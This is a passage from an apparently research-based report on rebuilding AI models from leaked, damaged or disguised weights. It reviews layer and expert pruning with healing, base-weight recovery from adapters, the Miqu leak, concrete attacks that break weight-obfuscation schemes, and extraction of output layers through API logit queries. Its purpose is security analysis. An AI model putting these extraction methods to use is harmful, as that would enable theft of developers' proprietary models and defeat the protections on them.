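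The loss also shows damage that the MMLU score doesn't. At 1.15 bits it rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about a third (e^−0.41 = 0.66). The recovery text can't explain this, because the copy at 2.03 bits had the same training and a loss of 3.33. An MMLU answer is a single letter, but an agent has to produce thousands of tokens in a row, which Brown and colleagues didn't test. Their best result is therefore close to level 2, a match on short tests, but whether it reaches level 3 is unknown.

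### Missing layers

In gpt-oss-120b, the layers' corrections add up to the final list of numbers:

h₃₆ = h₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f₃₆

Here h₀ is the token's entry in the table and each f is the correction from one layer. Removing a layer deletes its term and changes the later terms, because every later layer receives a different input. If the deleted term was small, those layers receive nearly the same input as before.

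The holder still has to keep the other layers in their original roles. Windowed and full-attention layers alternate in gpt-oss-120b, so software that renumbers the layers after a missing one gives each of those later layers the wrong attention type.

The best-known early evidence that models can work without some of their layers comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They deleted the block of layers whose output was most similar to its input, then healed the model by training it further on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half of its layers before its MMLU score collapsed, Mistral 7B about 35 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen models about 20 per cent. Each experiment ran on a single 40-gigabyte A100 processor. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the healing used at most 0.016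 per cent as many tokens.

Mathematics was much less robust. Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They suggest that the shallow layers store much of a model's knowledge, while the deeper ones matter for reasoning. After healing, the loss rose smoothly as they removed more layers, even where MMLU scores dropped to chance. A rebuilder with no access to the original would have to rely on the loss to check a repair, and could miss that collapse.

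Newer models that reason at length are even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on the 2024 AIME was near zero once 10 per cent of the layers were gone. In one comparison the AIME score collapsed after a single layer was removed, but in the main experiments the model mostly withstood the loss of one layer and failed after two or three.

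The damaged models often got stuck in loops. On one AIME problem, a model missing one layer correctly found that the prime it needed was 17, then kept repeating the same statement about 17. Wang and colleagues tried to repair such models with up to 10,000 worked examples. This helped most when two or three layers were missing, but the repaired models still performed far worse than the original, and the gap grew as they were given more tokens for thinking. They thought large-scale retraining might still work, but it would probably require the original training data.

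All of these researchers removed layers that seemed dispensable, but nobody selects the layers missing from a leaked copy that way. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compares removing layers from Llama-3-8B by testing which removals least reduced accuracy, by measuring how little each layer changed its input, and at random. The intact model scored 65.1 on MMLU.

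| Share of layers removed | Choice by accuracy | Choice by similarity | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, before healing | 63.0 | 44.1 | 25.5 |
| 25%, after healing | 61.6 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| 50%, before healing | 55.6 | 23.0 | 24.9 |
| 50%, after healing | 55.5 | 26.1 | 25.7 |

With a quarter of the layers missing at random, the model scored no better than guessing, and healing recovered less than a quarter of the lost score. Scores on other tests recovered more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, healing raised the randomly damaged model from 46.0 to 82.2, level with the original. But Hinostroza and colleagues healed each model on the training questions for the test it would take, and reported the best result from ten passes through them, so some of that recovery probably came from practice for the test. Broad knowledge, which a few thousand practice questions can't replace,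 was the slowest to recover.

The good results for chosen layers also depend on the test used to choose them, because even a careful choice preserves mainly the abilities that the test measures. When Hinostroza and colleagues used general web text to decide which quarter of the layers to remove, the accuracy method left an MMLU score of 28.5 instead of 63.0.

Chance matters so much because a model depends heavily on a few layers. In OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, removing layer 16 alone cut accuracy by an average of 66 per cent across ten datasets. That layer changes its input only slightly, but later layers amplify the change. Layer 8 was also critical, as were the first two and last two layers. Someone who lost one layer of OLMo at random would have about an 81 per cent chance of keeping all six critical layers. Losing eight at random would reduce that chance to about 15 per cent.

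None of these experiments combines random loss with large-scale retraining and long tasks. An experiment that did would best show what to expect from a damaged leak, or from a model that needs new layers because the developer withheld the originals or only some could be extracted from a device. The evidence suggests that a short healing run would often bring a model with a few missing layers to level 1, sometimes to level 2, but rarely to level 3.

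### Missing experts

Losing experts damages a model less than losing layers does, at least in models with many experts. If an expert is missing, the holder deletes its row from the router, which then sends the tokens meant for that expert to the next-best one. Each token still passes through every layer and uses the same number of experts.

Even a small loss affects many tokens. Each of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers has 128 experts, and the router picks four of them for each token. If every layer were missing one expert and the router used all experts equally often, about 3 per cent of tokens (4 / 128) would need a substitute in any given layer, but about 68 per cent would need one in at least one layer. If half of the experts were missing at random, all four of a token's preferred experts would be available in a given layer only 6 per cent of the time. The damage depends on how good the substitutes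 are.

If someone chooses the experts well, the substitutes can be remarkably good. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, scored each expert by its average contribution:

S = average of g × ‖f‖

Here g is the weight the router gives the expert, ‖f‖ is the size of the expert's output, and the average covers only the tokens for which the expert was active. They then deleted the lowest-scoring experts and did no recovery training. Scoring experts this way avoids discarding a specialist that the model uses rarely but relies on heavily when it does. A simpler method deletes the experts the model uses least often. The table compares the two methods on two large models after each removed half of the experts.

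| Test | Qwen3-Coder-480B, whole | By contribution | By frequency | Kimi K2, whole | By contribution | By frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Short coding tasks | 63.6 | 61.9 | 1.0 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| Tool use over several turns | 38.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 35.5 | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Multiple choice | 75.0 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 | 43.9 |

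This seems to reverse the pattern for layers, because the models kept their ability to fix bugs as agents while their multiple-choice scores fell. The reason is probably that Lasby and colleagues scored the experts in these models on text that included code, tool calls and records of agents fixing software, so the experts that remained were the ones such work requires. When they scored experts on general web text instead, coding accuracy collapsed, and some of the models could no longer produce coherent output. Results on one agent test also don't reliably predict results on another. With half of its experts removed, Kimi K2 fixed as many bugs as before, but its score for using tools over several turns fell by more than half.

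The frequency columns are more relevant to a leak. Keeping only the most frequently used half of the experts left both models unable to fix a single bug. They still scored 44 to 51 per cent on multiple choice, so a short test could make a useless agent look merely weak. A random half might do better or worse than the most used half, but there is no reason to expect it to match a selection made by someone who had the whole model and the right test data.

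More attempts can make up for some missing experts. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, gave models the same mathematics and coding problems hundreds or thousands of times, and measured both single-attempt accuracy and coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. When half of each model's experts were removed without recovery training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept 92.8 per cent of its single-attempt accuracy and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 75.8 per cent, and both kept all of their coverage. When half of their layers were removed, they kept only 9.4 and 5.4 per cent of their coverage, respectively.

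The comparison between experts and layers isn't quite even, since removing half of the layers also removes half of the attention blocks and much of the computation for each token. But losing those layers from a real copy would have the same effect. For someone with a partial copy, the kind of part that is missing matters more than the number of gigabytes missing.

The extra attempts require much more computation as more experts go missing. To reach 90 per cent of the original's coverage on the 2026 AIME, the whole Qwen model needed 20 attempts per problem. It needed 22 with half of its experts gone, and 1,319 and about 60 times as many tokens with 80 per cent gone. The holder also needs a way to recognize the correct answer among a thousand wrong ones. A programmer can do this with a good test suite, but an agent that sends an email or deletes a file may get only one try.

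A damaged large model may also perform no better than a smaller model that anyone can download whole. Song and Zheng removed 75 per cent of the experts from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The damaged model still solved 28 of 30 AIME problems at least once, but the intact Qwen3.5-35B-A3B matched that score and did better on both coding tests. For someone who has only a quarter of the experts, restoring the partial copy may not be worth the effort.

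### The base beneath an adapter

Recovery training has almost nothing to work on when an adapter is available without its base model. If the base is secret, a single adapter isn't enough to recover it, because infinitely many matrices have a shape that fits the adapter.

Several complete fine-tuned models that share a base can reveal it, though. Developers often merge an adapter into the base after training and distribute only the result. For one matrix, each version then has the form

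Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ

Here W is the shared base matrix and Mᵢ is the change that adapter i made. The holder has only the sums W + Mᵢ. Each Mᵢ is the product of two thin matrices, so it has low rank, meaning it contains far fewer independent numbers than W. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) exploits this weakness to find W with a method called Spectral DeTuning.

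The method first guesses W as the average of all the versions. It subtracts this guess from each version and keeps only the strongest components of each difference, up to the rank of the adapter, as the estimated changes. It then subtracts the estimated changes from the versions and averages again to get a better guess. It repeats these steps until the guess stops changing much. The method works better if it allows only the strongest few components at first and adds the others later. It doesn't need training data and doesn't have to run the model.

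Two versions aren't enough to identify the base model. Their difference, M₁ − M₂, combines the two changes, and it can be split into two low-rank parts in many ways, each giving a different base that fits the evidence equally well. In theory, a third version with an unrelated change would usually rule out the false splits, but Horwitz and colleagues used more in practice. They recovered an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion from five versions each. For Mistral 7B, they used twelve versions after ordinary fine-tuning and eight after further training on human preferences.

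The recovery was almost exact, and for Mistral 7B it took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors. A sufficiently accurate W restores all of the model's abilities together, whereas healing restores them one by one. But the weights have to be very accurate. Mistral's preference-trained versions gave the lowest weight error of any model in the study, yet the recovered model's text matched the base model's well only once eight versions were used. Horwitz and colleagues warn against comparing weight errors between models, which is another reason to doubt the 160-fold claim for Llama-3-70B.

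A holder can also check whether two models share a base. If two models were fine-tuned from the same base with adapters, the difference between their weights has low rank. Horwitz and colleagues added a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it was identifiable because its difference from every other model had full rank.

The method doesn't cover full fine-tuning, in which training may change every weight independently. Horwitz and colleagues say this is probably the hardest case. In early 2024 they also knew of no major model family whose developer had released several versions made with adapters. Anyone who can use the method already has several working models. The recovered base model gives them a cleaner starting point for new training, so it helps mainly with level 4.

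### Miqu

The January 2024 leak of Miqu shows that a compressed copy can be useful without repair. An anonymous user posted a model with about 70 billion weights on Hugging Face in three compressed versions, nominally at 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, soon confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had built it by training Llama 2 further.

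That origin solved the architecture problem, because programs that could run Llama 2 could also run Miqu. People had it working on their own machines almost immediately. The 5-bit version was only about a third the size of a 16-bit version, but this is mild compression by the standards of Brown and colleagues. Early users reported impressive results on informal tests.

They also began to build on it. One user expanded the 5-bit file to 16 bits per weight, and others merged or fine-tuned the result. The expansion couldn't restore the lost precision, but it put the weights into a form that ordinary training software accepts. Miqu therefore reached level 1 at once and level 4 soon afterwards, though only in the sense that hobbyists could adapt it. It is harder to say whether it reached level 2, because Mistral never published the uncompressed weights for outsiders to compare it with.

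## Releases that keep part of the model secret

Miqu leaked through an early customer that held a copy of the weights. Many customers want such a copy, including hospitals and government agencies, which often can't let their data leave the building. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that equipment on customers' own premises accounted for 15.9 per cent of world spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, describe the same conflict on phones, where a local model protects the user's privacy but puts the developer's weights on a device the user controls.

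A developer can give a customer a model with a piece missing or disguised. The aim is to let the customer run the model without being able to copy it, resell it or train it further. This works only if outsiders can't restore what the developer withheld. Removing dangerous knowledge before release is different, because then nobody is supposed to have the missing piece.

### TaylorMLP

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme called TaylorMLP. The developer withholds some of the weights and publishes numbers computed from them that give the same answers more slowly. A customer could try this slower version on private data, then sign a contract to get the original weights.

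The scheme applies to the feed-forward block in each layer, which does the job that the experts do in gpt-oss. The block multiplies its input by one matrix to get a list of numbers z, adds a bias b to each, applies the activation function A, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A single weight w in the second matrix therefore contributes

w × A(z + b)

The developer publishes the first matrix but hides w and b. To make the block usable without them, TaylorMLP replaces A with a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point from its height, slope and higher derivatives at that point:

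A(z + b) ≈ Σ A⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n! × (z − z₀)ⁿ

Here A⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of A, n runs from 0 to a limit N, and z₀ is the midpoint of the values that z takes on a large collection of text. The developer multiplies each coefficient by w and publishes only the products:

θₙ = w × A⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

The zeroth product also includes a constant that the block adds at the end. A user computes z with the public matrix, multiplies the powers of (z − z₀) by the published numbers and adds the results. The values of w and b never appear on their own.

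Wang, Chuang and colleagues hid 1.31 billion weights of Meta's Llama-3-8B this way, about a sixth of the model. With N = 4, the model matched the original's average score of 0.440 on four tests, but each token took 4.3 times as long. Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2 needed N = 8 to match their originals closely, which made them 8.7 and 3.9 times slower. The researchers intended the slowdown to make large-scale unauthorized use unattractive.

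Wang, Chuang and colleagues claimed that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the original weights from the numbers that TaylorMLP publishes. Their experiments didn't test this claim, because they didn't use those numbers, which an attacker would look at first. The researchers replaced the hidden weights with random ones and tried to relearn them, first from the training questions for each test and then by imitating the original model's outputs. Both attempts failed badly. Mistral 7B's average score fell from 0.461 to 0.078, and Llama-3-8B's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose from 12.7 to more than 250. These results are weak evidence even about relearning, because the retrained Mistral model scored 0.12 on MMLU, where guessing scores 0.25. A score that low suggests that the training had broken the model's ability to answer at all.

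### Recovering the hidden weights

In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the published numbers to recover nearly all of the hidden weights on an ordinary 20-core computer without a graphics processor.

| Model | Hidden weights | Recovered to within 1% | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 seconds | $0.01 |
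| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 2 minutes | $0.05 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.15 billion | 99.88% | 7 minutes | $0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.44 billion | 100.00% | 5 minutes | $0.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.83 billion | 100.00% | under 10 minutes | $0.22 |

The percentages cover only the weights that TaylorMLP had transformed. The other 10 billion or so weights in Llama-2-13B were public from the start, so the attacker ends up with the whole model. Yang and colleagues compared weights and didn't test the restored models, but storing weights in 4 bits usually introduces errors larger than 1 per cent and does little harm to a model's performance.

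The transformation hid so little because it treats every weight separately and publishes several numbers about each one. Write s for z₀ + b. Dividing one published number by another cancels w:

θ₁ / (2 × θ₂) = A′(s) / A″(s)

The left side is known and the right side depends only on s, so a standard numerical method can find s. Dividing θ₁ by A′(s) then gives w. For example, if A is SiLU, w is 0.5 and s is 1, the developer publishes 0.464 and 0.0756. The left side is then 0.464 / (2 × 0.0756) ≈ 3.07, and solving for s gives 1, which in turn gives w = 0.5. If a second value of s fits the same ratio, another pair of published numbers can rule it out. Llama models normally have no biases, so s equals z₀, which is public, and finding w takes a single division.

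With N = 4, TaylorMLP publishes five numbers for each weight it hides, so an attacker has far more equations than unknowns. The few failures in the OPT models came from rounding errors. Publishing more terms makes the model slower and more accurate but also gives the attacker more equations.

### Defining a secure release

Yang and colleagues argue that TaylorMLP failed partly because nobody had stated precisely what it was supposed to prevent. They propose defining security through games, as cryptographers do. In each game, the developer trains a model W, generates keys if the scheme uses them, and publishes a transformed version W′. An attacker receives W′ and any public key. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage.

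TaylorMLP fails both the weight-recovery game and the efficient-inference game. In the first, the attacker wins by producing weights close enough to W. This is a weak test, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because a thief may be content with different weights that work equally well. The efficient-inference game is a stricter test, in which the attacker receives an input and wins by computing the released model's output with less computation than W′ requires. A scheme that passes this second test also prevents weight recovery, provided that recovery takes little computation compared with running W′, because anyone who recovered W could run it.

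The third game borrows from the definition of secure encryption. The attacker sees two original models, W₀ and W₁, trained on the same data, together with a released version of one of them, and must say which one it came from. The attacker's advantage is

2 × |P(correct) − 1/2|

which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for certainty. As written, this game may be impossible for a useful scheme to pass. The released model has to give the same outputs as its original, so the attacker can run all three models on some text and see which original matches. Cryptographers who define a similar property for disguised computer programs avoid this problem by requiring the two programs to compute the same function, and a workable version for models would probably need a similar condition.

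Yang and colleagues also want designers to prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem mathematicians already believe is hard, and to have people try to break the scheme before anyone relies on it. This testing matters because a developer who learns that a scheme is broken can fix only the next release.

### Disguised weights and a key in an enclave

TaylorMLP has no secret key, so everything the user needs to run the model is in the files. The other approach stores a secret in a secure enclave on the user's machine, where the user can't read it. Running the whole model in the enclave would be simplest, but the enclaves in ordinary processors have little memory and no graphics processor, and *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that this takes 112 times the normal running time.

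Designers therefore divide the work between the enclave and the graphics processor. Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying an input X by a weight matrix W. The enclave gives the graphics processor a disguised matrix W̃, the graphics processor computes XW̃, and the enclave removes the disguise from the result. In one scheme, the enclave shuffles the columns of W, so the results come back in the wrong order, and only the enclave stores the correct order. Other schemes multiply each column by a secret number or add a secret pattern.

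A completely random mask R would be very secure. The graphics processor would compute X(W + R), and the enclave would subtract XR. But computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so the enclave might as well compute XW itself. A practical mask therefore has to be simple enough to remove with little computation, and attackers exploit that simplicity.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, found one weakness in almost all of the fast schemes. If each column is treated as an arrow, shuffling changes the order of the arrows and scaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Fine-tuning also changes the directions very little. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker can therefore match each disguised column to the public column with the closest direction and restore the original order. The attacker then estimates the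 lengths and finishes with a short run of recovery training, on less than 1 per cent as much data as the original fine-tuning used.

They tested this on versions of BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, an image classifier, protected by five published schemes. The rebuilt models performed 1.67 times as well as models an attacker could train without the disguised weights. The figure was 1.70 with no protection, so the disguises protected the models very little. Of the earlier schemes they surveyed, only GroupCover hid the directions, and it required much more computation in the enclave.

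### The short life of ArrowCloak

Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak, which turns each column w before shuffling:

w̄ = p × w + q × v

The numbers p and q differ from column to column, but the vector v is the same for the whole matrix. The method worked well against their own attack. They also argued that undoing it amounted to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography.

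Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke this scheme about a year later in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). The scheme adds a multiple of the same vector v to every column, so v is the strongest pattern in the disguised matrix, and a standard decomposition finds it. Once the attacker removes that direction from both the public and the disguised columns, the old comparison of directions works again. The attack needs no training data or queries to the protected model. On BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, it took 11.5 seconds. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the protected ones on 94.4 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs.

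The security argument for ArrowCloak ran in the wrong direction. To prove that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as Learning with Errors, one must show that a method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve Learning with Errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation so that it resembled Learning with Errors. They were attempting the kind of proof that Yang and colleagues ask for, and one of the leading security conferences accepted their paper with the error in it.

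The obvious repair is to use more than one shared vector. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, where most matrices have columns of 768 entries. The last column of the table shows the calculated work the enclave would do to remove the mask, as a fraction of the work needed to multiply by the whole 768 × 768 matrix. For r shared vectors, this fraction is 2r / 768.

| Shared vectors | Agreement of the rebuilt model | Enclave's work to remove the mask |
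|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 17% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 33% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 67% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 133% |

The test has two possible answers, so 48 per cent agreement is no better than guessing, which means 512 vectors do stop this attack. But with that many vectors, removing the mask would take the enclave more computation than doing the multiplication itself.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, then showed that the problem goes beyond any one scheme. They wrote seven published disguises as special cases of

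W̃ = (W + S + L) × D × Π

where S changes a few scattered entries, L adds a pattern built from a few shared vectors, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. A single attack worked on the five schemes they tested and on all four operations combined. It compares several disguised copies of the same matrix, and the enclave supplies these itself, because many schemes change their keys regularly as a precaution.

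The models tested had between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights. The rebuilt versions averaged about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.1 per cent for unprotected models and 62.5 per cent for models trained without the disguised weights. When ArrowCloak protected the largest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attacker's rebuilt version scored 88.5 per cent on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The unprotected model scored 91.4 per cent.

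The 62.5 per cent is probably too low, which makes the attack look more necessary than it was. On a sentiment test with two possible answers, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 51 per cent after training on roughly 670 labelled examples. A better-tuned training run should do better than guessing. This doesn't affect the main finding about how close the rebuilt models came to the unprotected ones.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a new disguise that mixes columns with other columns and rows with other rows. Their attack gained nothing from it on average, but ArrowCloak also withstood the attack its designers had in mind. Zhou and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to the new disguise, and they say they don't claim general security.

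### The cost in speed

Xiong et al. reported that LoRO, one of the five schemes that Zhou and colleagues broke, made a model only 1.49 times slower. A model protected by ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times faster than the same model entirely inside an enclave. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted numbers offer proofs of security, but *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) puts their typical slowdown at more than a hundredfold. A ten-second answer would then take over a quarter of an hour, and an agent that queries the model hundreds of times for one task would be too slow to be useful.

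Shortcuts inside the enclave add risks. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, also from 2026, examines designs that save time by preparing their secret noise in advance. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and propose one meant to be both secure and fast.

Better hardware may make the choice unnecessary. NVIDIA's recent server processors have their own enclaves, so a customer with the right machine could run a whole model inside one without exposing disguised weights. The attacks above don't apply to that arrangement, and its security depends on the chip. Liu and colleagues note that mature support is still largely limited to such servers, which excludes phones and most machines already in use.

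### Hidden parts that have to be relearned

ArrowCloak had the same basic flaw as TaylorMLP, in that the published numbers nearly determined the hidden ones. A 768 × 768 matrix has about 590,000 weights. ArrowCloak's secret for that matrix consists of v, the values of p and q, and the order of the columns, about 3,000 numbers in all. An attacker who works out those 3,000 can calculate all the weights from the published numbers.

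A developer can leave some weights out of the release altogether. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits each weight matrix into components of decreasing strength. The strength falls off quickly, so a few of them can account for much of the matrix's effect. Those components stay in an enclave or on the developer's server, and the customer's machine does most of the computation with the rest. The researchers claim that the method is provably secure and loses no accuracy, and say that the delay comes mainly from the network.

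If the claim holds, an attacker can't compute the missing part and has to relearn it. A proof about what the exchanged messages reveal wouldn't show how much training that would take. A few strong components have the same mathematical form as an adapter, which people routinely train on modest hardware. If 100 components were missing from a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the attacker would have to learn about 820,000 numbers, 5 per cent as many as the full matrix contains. Training an adapter to replace the strongest components is harder than training one to adjust an intact model, but the amount to learn is small.

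Hiding whole layers leaves a larger gap. Earlier designs, mostly for image recognition, often chose what to protect by layer depth. *SecureInfer* (2025) argues that this suits language models poorly because they spread sensitive information across many layers. Hiding the early layers is still a reasonable way to make the public part useless. OLMo's first two layers, for example, were among its most critical.

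In that situation, unlike with a damaged leak, the hidden layers still run every time the customer uses the model, and they have to pass their results to the public layers. If those results are readable outside the enclave, each token gives the attacker a full example of what the missing layers should produce. In gpt-oss-120b, each example would be a list of 2,880 numbers, which is much more informative than the single next token that ordinary training provides. A developer should therefore assume that a small hidden part will be copied eventually, unless the enclave also disguises what passes in and out.

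Relearning also depends on whether the attacker can get the training data. Zhou and colleagues protected models fine-tuned on public datasets, so anyone could have rebuilt those models by repeating the fine-tuning. They limited the attacker to 1 per cent of the data to simulate an attack on a company whose training data is private. A hospital's records or a software firm's agent logs would be much harder for an attacker to replace.

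The attacks on enclave schemes are also limited because they all start from a public model that closely resembles the secret one. If a developer trains from scratch and never publishes a related model, the attacker has no such reference. Liu and colleagues' method could still find the shared vector, because that step uses only the disguised weights, but the attacker would need another way to put the columns in order. Companies that build on open weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, lack this protection because their starting model is public.

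## Recovering parts of a model through its interface or its hardware

A developer can disclose some of a model's weights without ever releasing or losing a file. Customers of a closed model send it text over the internet and receive numbers that depend on the weights. People who own a car or a drone with a model inside can measure the processor while it runs. Either group may be able to calculate weights from what they observe.

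Researchers call recovering a model through its interface or hardware model stealing or model extraction. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, found that most attacks train a substitute to imitate the target's answers. This copies some of the target's behavior but recovers none of its weights. Fewer attacks try to recover the weights themselves.

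### Finding the last layer from a model's scores

The last step of a language model, z = W h, multiplies a hidden vector h by the output matrix W to produce a much longer vector of logits, z. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference in length to recover W from models OpenAI was then selling.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 shows how. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and suppose that three prompts produce the hidden lists (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). An outsider sees only the logits:

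| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also produce a column that is a weighted sum of the first two, because only two hidden numbers change from prompt to prompt. The outsider can therefore tell that the hidden dimension is 2 without seeing W or h.

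Nobody could spot this by eye in a table with thousands of columns, so the attack uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures the strength of each independent pattern in a matrix. These strengths, called singular values, are 15.1, 3.3 and 0 for the example table. The number of non-zero values, here two, is the hidden dimension. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so Carlini and colleagues look for a sudden drop in the values.

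The table also contains a version of the output matrix. Its first two columns equal W × G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden lists. The outsider doesn't know G, and no number of logits would reveal it exactly, because

(W G) × (G⁻¹ h) = W h

Recovering the layer "up to a linear transformation" means that a model with the output matrix W G and hidden lists G⁻¹ h would give the same logits as the original.

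No company was handing out full lists of logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. A customer could push four tokens into the top five beside the usual favorite, R, and calculate how far each one's logit was from R's:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Here the y's are the returned log-probabilities and B is the bias. The customer works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time to get a column of the table. Finding only the hidden dimension takes fewer queries, because the number of tokens needed is slightly larger than the hidden dimension, rather than the entire vocabulary.

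Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models. Five of their results were within one of the true hidden dimension. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five closed models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
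| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full matrix only for ada and babbage. After they corrected for the unknown G, the typical error per weight was less than 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models.

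### Changes to the interfaces and later attacks

Google changed its interface before *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* came out, and OpenAI changed its own on March 3, 2024, according to the paper's web page. These changes made the attack harder or more expensive, but OpenAI, at least, kept some of the features the attack relies on. More than a year later, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's interface as offering a bias and the log-probability of the most likely token.

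A customer who can adjust token biases can recover logits even if the interface returns no probabilities. The customer raises a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The best version Carlini and colleagues found needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the method they used on OpenAI's models. The output matrix of gpt-oss-120b has about 579 million entries, and collecting that many logits would take about 145 million queries at 0.25 per logit, or 2.1 billion at 3.7.

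Removing the logit bias setting would stop every known version of the attack, but customers use it legitimately, for example to block unwanted words. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding fake dimensions to the last layer, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions with little effect on its predictions.

The newest attack recovers a constant added to every logit, which earlier methods couldn't detect because it changes neither the probabilities nor the chosen token. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding exposes it. Computers store these numbers on a grid whose spacing doubles at every power of two. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one model, and 29.875 and 27.875 in another, so the probabilities are identical. A user adds 2 to the first token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second's, which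 should put the second token just ahead. In the first model, both totals land at about 32, where the grid is coarse enough to round them to the same number, and the first token can win the tie. In the second model, the totals fall just below 32, where the grid is twice as fine, so the second token stays ahead and the user can distinguish the models from a single output token.

If the user knows a logit's approximate value, at most 52 such queries determine it exactly. Chen and Gong combined this with the older method to recover the whole output layer of TinyStories-260K from its token choices alone, again up to a linear transformation. But the model is very small, with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, and the recovery still required about 1.4 million token choices across 96 prompts.

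All of these experiments ran on servers that the researchers controlled. When Chen and Gong changed how many requests the server processed together, 15 of 16 recovered pairs of logits changed. A commercial service groups requests according to its traffic, so the attack would probably be much harder there. A provider can also block it by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. This hides the constant but still exposes the differences between logits.

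Another refinement would narrow down the unknown G. Most models rescale h to a fixed length before the last step, so the possible values of h lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) calls this practically infeasible for large models because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling that dimension would make the calculation take 64 times as long. There is also little reason to do it, because it would make the recovered last layer more exact without revealing any other layer.

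### Size without ability

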